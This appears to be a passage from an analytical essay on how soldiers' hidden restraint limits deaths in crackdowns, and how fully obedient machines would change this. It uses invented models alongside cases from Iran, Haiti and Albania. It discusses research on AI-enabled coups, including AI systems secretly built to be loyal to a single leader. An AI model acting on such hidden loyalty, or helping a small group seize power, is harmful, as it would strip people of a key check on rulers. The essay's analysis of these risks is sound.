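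Estimates of that toll differ by a factor of about ten. The government reported 3,117 deaths. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-registered activist organization, had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, 5,858 of them protesters, and was investigating another 17,091. Its confirmed count passed 7,000 in early February. Iran International had estimated at least 12,000 deaths by 13 January, and other estimates for the middle of the month went up to 20,000. Some later estimates reached 30,000 or more.

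HRANA's confirmed count includes only deaths it could document, so it is probably too low, especially during a blackout. If every case under investigation had proved to be a separate death, the total would have been 23,312. The larger estimates are meant to include people whom nobody had yet identified, so they are more complete if their sources are good, but much too high if their sources are bad.

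Even the government's figure is higher than the largest estimate given earlier for Beijing in 1989, which was about 2,600, though the Iranian figure covers a whole country. Iran International reported that most of the killing took place on two nights, 8 and 9 January. Human shooters can evidently kill thousands of people in a short time when a government orders it and chooses who will carry it out.

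A high toll limits how much restraint there can have been. If M is the largest number of people that the forces could have killed under the order, and D is the number they did kill, the lethality reduction is at most

1 − D ÷ M

The table uses an invented ceiling of 40,000 and treats each toll as if government forces had caused every death:

| Deaths | Highest possible lethality reduction |
|---:|---:|
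| 3,117 | 92% |
| 6,221 | 84% |
| 12,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 25% |

Restraint could have prevented at most a quarter of the potential deaths if the highest toll is correct, and nearly all of them if the government's figure is correct. The estimate depends just as much on the ceiling. If the forces could have killed 120,000 people, a toll of 30,000 would allow a reduction of up to 75 percent. Estimating the ceiling would require knowing the size of the crowds, the number of armed men and the amount of ammunition they carried.

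A large toll also doesn't require every shooter to be willing. With the hit and death rates from the earlier invented example, a man who fires 100 rounds at a crowd kills 1.25 people on average, so 9,600 such men would kill 12,000. If another 9,600 men fired into the air, the lethality reduction would be 50 percent, even though the crackdown was one of the deadliest in recent history.

Some deaths may have had little to do with the shooters' intentions. Security forces raided a hospital in the city of Ilam on 4 and 5 January, apparently to arrest wounded protesters and seize bodies. According to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, the forces' presence at hospitals deterred many injured people from seeking care. Without care, more of the people who are hit die, so the same death toll could come from fewer accurate shots.

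The sudden increase in killing suggests that orders mattered more than any change in the shooters' willingness. The monitoring group Iran Human Rights called 7 January the deadliest day of the protests up to then, with 13 confirmed deaths. If the security forces killed thousands over the next two nights, a change of conscience is unlikely to explain so rapid an increase. The crowds were much larger by then, and the government may have sent different units, so orders were probably not the only cause. But hidden restraint probably does not explain the low tolls of the first days.

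Records of refusals and punishments could narrow the range of estimates, particularly if they identified the unit and the order. Evidence that commanders had withdrawn reluctant units before 8 January would suggest that they were selecting more willing troops. Arrests afterwards would show that some unwilling men had still been deployed. The blackout made such evidence harder to obtain because it cut off soldiers and their families.

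## Estimating what fully obedient machines would change

Replacing soldiers with automated enforcers would end hidden restraint at the moment of firing. It would also end open defection by the shooters, and leaders who no longer feared either might order more crackdowns. A model that separates these effects has four terms:

expected deaths = g(1 − d)(1 − q)D

Here g is the chance that leaders give the order to shoot, d is the chance that the forces that receive it openly defect, q is the share of shooters who secretly hold back, and D is the full-obedience toll. The result is an average over many similar crises, including those where nobody gives the order. Fully obedient machines would reduce d and q to zero and might raise g.

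The formula assumes that a defection prevents all the deaths. This often overstates its effect, because a government can replace a commander, as it replaced Xu Qinxian. If other troops carry out 40 percent of the killing after a defection, researchers should multiply d by 0.6. The formula also omits compensation, which they can include by replacing q with q(1 − c), where c is the share of prevented deaths that extra firing offsets.

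### Two invented cases

Suppose an order to repress would lead to 1,000 deaths in each of two countries if the forces fully obeyed it. One country has a cautious leader, who would give the order more often if he trusted his forces. The other has a determined leader, who is equally likely to give it whether or not he trusts them.

| | Cautious leader | Determined leader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an order (g) | 0.3, or 0.5 with machines | 0.5 |
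| Chance of defection (d) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share who hold back (q) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected deaths with human forces | 204 | 190 |
| Added by removing hidden restraint | 51 | 285 |
| Added by removing defection | 45 | 25 |
| Added by more frequent orders | 200 | 0 |
| Expected deaths with machines | 500 | 500 |

The totals are almost the same in both countries, but hidden restraint accounts for 17 percent of the increase under the cautious leader and 92 percent under the determined one. The cautious leader's forces would shoot in about 26 percent of crises and kill 800 people each time, while the determined leader's forces would shoot in about 48 percent and kill 400.

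The split depends on the sequence in which the calculation removes the obstacles, because the terms multiply. Under the cautious leader, removing hidden restraint first adds only 51 deaths, since most crises never reach the point where anyone could hold back. If the calculation first removes defection and raises g to 0.5, removing hidden restraint adds 100. Depending on the sequence, defection accounts for 36 to 75 deaths and more frequent orders for 136 to 200. Averaged over all six sequences, hidden restraint accounts for about 75 deaths, defection for 55 and more frequent orders for 167. Under the determined leader, the sequence hardly matters, and hidden restraint accounts for 285 to 300 deaths.

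Ratios avoid this problem. Under the cautious leader, removing hidden restraint multiplies expected deaths by 1.25, removing defection multiplies them by 1.18, and more frequent orders multiply them by 1.67, whatever the sequence of the changes.

### Which case is closer to the historical evidence

The historical evidence fits the cautious leader's country somewhat better. Countermeasures probably keep the share who hold back at the scene well below 60 percent in most planned crackdowns. Open defection also seems more common than the 5 percent in the second case. Dworschak's data record it in 22 percent of the campaign-years with available information, and the military declined to use large-scale force in 15 of the 40 "dictator's endgames".

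That last figure comes from crises in which the dictator could not survive without the army, so it is too high for ordinary protests, but it shows how much the results depend on d. Raising d from 0.15 to 0.375 under the cautious leader lowers expected deaths with human forces to 150. Removing hidden restraint then adds about 38 deaths, and removing defection adds about 113.

The rise in g, the chance of an order, is the least well supported estimate. Algeria in 2019 suggests that fear of disobedience can deter an order, but nobody has measured how often it does. If machines raised g from 0.3 to only 0.35, more frequent orders would add 50 deaths, about as many as each of the other two changes.

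The determined leader's case is more plausible when protests surprise a government that has no special force ready. It may then have to send local conscripts, with too few officers to see where each man aims. The bounds from Kent State are wide enough to include a q of 0.6 in a single incident. Even with a q that high, compensation could shrink the effect. If extra firing offsets half of the reduction in deaths, the determined leader's human forces kill 333 people on average instead of 190, and removing hidden restraint adds 143 deaths instead of 285.

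### Accuracy, numbers and killing beyond orders

Both cases keep D at 1,000, but machines could change the full-obedience toll as well. In the invented unit described earlier, one round in twenty hit somebody and 1,000 rounds killed 12.5 people. A machine that hit somebody with one round in five would kill 50 people with the same ammunition. But if the crowd runs once a certain number of people have fallen, better aim ends the firing sooner without changing the toll. Accuracy could even lower the toll, because a ruler who can pick out and kill twenty organizers might make the movement collapse without firing on the thousands of people around them.

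A ruler who relies on people is also limited to the shooters he can find, pay and trust, and some of those must watch the others. Fully obedient machines don't need to be watched. A government with enough of them could confront crowds in twenty cities on the same night, where it might once have had loyal troops for only two or three.

Fully obedient machines would save some lives. Human forces sometimes kill more people than their orders require, or kill without any order, because they are frightened or want revenge. The soldiers at Kent State probably fired without an order. A machine would also obey an order to hold fire, so a leader who wanted to avoid deaths would be more likely to succeed.

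If human forces kill an average of 100 people in the 70 percent of crises where the cautious leader gives no order, the expected human total rises by 70 deaths, and switching to machines adds 226 expected deaths instead of 296. Human forces would have to kill about 423 people in each of those crises before machines became the less deadly choice. For a leader who would never give the order, any unordered killing by human forces makes machines safer, provided that the machines work as intended.

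If machines misidentified people as threats, the resulting deaths would offset some of those the machines prevented by not panicking. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines autonomous weapons, which use sensors to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It argues that people may not know how to behave in front of such a weapon, and that it could misclassify their anxiety as a threat. Crowds are particularly difficult because peaceful protesters may wear masks or carry mock weapons, and a person defending himself can look like an attacker.

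Vague orders pose a different problem. At Jatrabari in Bangladesh, each police officer had to decide what clearing the road "at all costs" meant. Someone would have to turn that phrase into rules for a machine about whom to shoot and when to stop. An engineer could save many lives by choosing cautious rules, or cause far more deaths than the ruler intended by taking the words literally. "Full obedience" to such an order has no single meaning until someone writes the rules, so D depends on how they write them.

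### The argument that automation removes a check on rulers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they depend on people to run them. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and this restrains them. If a government harms its forces, or the people they come from, too badly, the forces might overthrow it or stand by while others do. Whole forces or individual members can also refuse particular orders.

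In the formula, the danger of losing the army's support lowers g, and refusals appear in d. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both of these restraints, but they do not separately discuss hidden restraint, which appears in q. They also expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it can put pressure on them. Fewer protests would then reach the point where someone had to decide whether to shoot.

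*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. People who want to take or keep power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that can do the work of these people could be loyal to a single leader, either openly or because someone has secretly built that loyalty into them. A small group could then do what once required much of an army.

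Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat this obedience as avoidable, and propose that developers and governments design AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. An armed machine built on such a system might refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd. It would refuse openly, because it would have no need to fake a jammed gun, so the ruler would know that he needed different machines or software. Fully obedient machines are therefore the extreme case, and the formula can describe less obedient ones by leaving d above zero.

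Nuclear weapons raise the same question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can allow for the disobedience that people have shown. It also predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI systems are faster and potentially cheaper. If so, armies might lose the check that human disobedience provides, even if no ruler planned to remove it.

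Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would not act out of fear or anger, but would also lack people's natural inhibition against killing. It also doubts that machines will ever read human behaviour as well as people do. The argument about inhibition does not depend on that doubt, because a machine that recognised a peaceful crowd perfectly could still fire on it if ordered to.

Obedient machines could make a leader much harder to remove without raising the death toll, so comparing death tolls alone could miss this change. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power with little or no actual violence. If people stay at home because they expect machines to obey any order to shoot, leaders have less reason to give one. Suppose this lowers g under the cautious leader from 0.3 to 0.2. Expected deaths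 would then be 200 with machines, slightly below the 204 with human forces.

### People behind the machines

One reply to this argument is that machines still depend on people to pass on orders, load weapons, charge batteries and make repairs. These people can hold back in familiar ways. A technician can report a fault that does not exist, and a general can delay sending the order to the control room. If each of 50 technicians looks after 20 drones and 15 of them secretly ground theirs, 300 of the 1,000 drones never fly. This could reduce lethality by 30 percent, just as if three in ten soldiers had aimed high.

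The weakness of this reply is that a ruler would need far fewer willing people. If only 2 percent of an army of 100,000 would help to kill protesters, those 2,000 soldiers would be too few for a crackdown that needed 5,000, but forty times as many as one that needed 50 technicians. The ruler could also pay 50 people well and watch them closely. The technicians may never see the crowd, which removes one reason Serbian police were reluctant to shoot in 2000.

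A strike by mechanics or a shortage of parts might disable a fleet within months, but most of the killing in Iran in January 2026 reportedly happened over just two nights. Machines that were already armed and charged could finish such a crackdown before maintenance became a problem. Refusals by suppliers are more likely to affect a long campaign, or to stop a government from acquiring the machines.

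A different objection is that governments already find people who obey, as Iran's rulers did, which leaves little disobedience for machines to remove. If a government has reduced q to 0.05 and d to 0.02 by choosing its forces carefully, fully obedient machines would raise expected deaths by only about 7 percent, unless D or g also changed.

This objection is much stronger for governments with large, loyal forces than for others. A leader whose army would probably refuse orders to repress, as most of Grewal's Algerian respondents expected theirs to do, could gain far more from obedient machines. Building a loyal force takes years and antagonizes the regular army, whereas a government might buy machines from abroad in months. Automation could therefore matter most in countries where soldiers' reluctance currently protects people, including some with elected governments.

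A more general criticism is that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in every scenario it examines, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. The claim about crackdowns assumes much less. Even if AI made no further progress, a machine that drops explosives wherever a small loyal crew sends it would reduce a ruler's dependence on a large army.

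### Armed machines in use by late 2026

The deadliest documented example among police forces is Haiti, where security forces have used quadcopters strapped with explosives against gangs since March 2025. Reuters (2026) reports a Human Rights Watch count of more than 1,200 deaths, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children. Many strikes hit densely populated parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The civilian figure covers people who were reportedly not gang members, so its accuracy depends on how well witnesses and investigators could identify gang members.

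IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports 29 recorded drone attacks from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January. One strike killed 57 people. Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026) cites OHCHR's count of at least 514 people killed in security operations against gangs between July and September 2026, which does not separate drone strikes from gunfire.

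People still run these operations. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United Nations office in Haiti attributed the strikes to a task force that Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé had established. The Republic describes it as a mix of police units and private contractors outside the oversight of the national police. IntelliNews reports that one contractor, Vectus Global, which belongs to the former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince, sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract. Crews also handle the explosives, and two police officers died in August 2025 when a drone accidentally detonated at their base.

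Haiti's gangs are heavily armed and control much of the capital, so these strikes do not test whether crews would attack peaceful protesters. They do show how a government can bypass its regular police by combining selected units with hired specialists, which supports the objection that governments can already find willing people. The strikes also show that drones let a small organization kill on a scale that might otherwise require a much larger force.

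Police in Albania have used drones directly against a crowd, though without lethal weapons. On 28 November 2026, thousands of people gathered in central Tirana to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign, and some threw stones and Molotov cocktails. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) cites a journalist who described drones dropping six tear gas canisters each, then returning to ministry roofs for six more. Hospitals treated 61 people after the clashes, but police also used water cannons and other tear gas, so the drones' share of the injuries is unknown.

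People could still hold back when reloading the drones. A hypothetical drone that carries six canisters and makes a trip every ten minutes drops 36 in an hour. If the crew on the roof takes five minutes longer than necessary to reload it each time, the drone drops only 24. Slow reloading in Tirana would not have been hidden restraint as defined here, because the canisters held tear gas. The same delay would count if the drones carried explosives and the crew had orders to kill.

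In the United States, police drones mostly watch people. Techdirt's *surveillance drones*, a collection of news posts, reports that more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had federal waivers to automate drone flights by February 2026. The waivers let drones fly to emergencies with less human piloting but do not authorize them to use force. Other police forces use unarmed drones to give orders, and Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) describes one example.

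Surveillance fleets could make it easier to arm drones later, because the police would already have the aircraft, operators and control rooms. Privacy International (2026) warns that military technologies tend to move rapidly into law enforcement. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' own policies than on laws. His main example is Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, whose chief executive called it "ultimately misguided" for companies to ban uses such as arming drones. The chief executive was answering a question about the military, so the remark does not show that Skydio plans to sell armed drones to police.

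Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned pilot programmes for autumn 2026 in schools in Georgia and Florida. Its drones are meant to distract an attacker, crash into them or shoot irritants at them. San Francisco changed its policy in 2022 to ban police from using robots for deadly force, but Guariglia wants bans to cover drones and less lethal weapons too. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026), he writes that many American lawmakers and residents are realizing that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots.

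International rules are also incomplete. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. By 2025 at least 129 countries supported negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. At UN talks on the subject in November 2026, experts warned that few regulations existed.

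None of the reports from Haiti or Albania describes a drone that chose its own target. These drones are not automated enforcers as long as somebody can decline to steer, arm or release the weapon. An operator who wants to spare people can steer away and blame a lost signal. But the drone's camera and flight log can record his actions, so a supervisor may catch him more easily than a sergeant could catch a rifleman aiming slightly high. Drones could therefore reduce hidden restraint well before anyone removes the human operator.

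The same records could help researchers measure hidden restraint. Suppose crews report faults on 5 percent of training flights and 20 percent of flights against crowds. The gap of 15 percentage points would be a starting estimate. Jamming, thrown stones and rushed repairs would explain some of the gap, and engineers could test for those causes by examining the aircraft. Researchers would need access to the logs, but the government that gave the order holds them.
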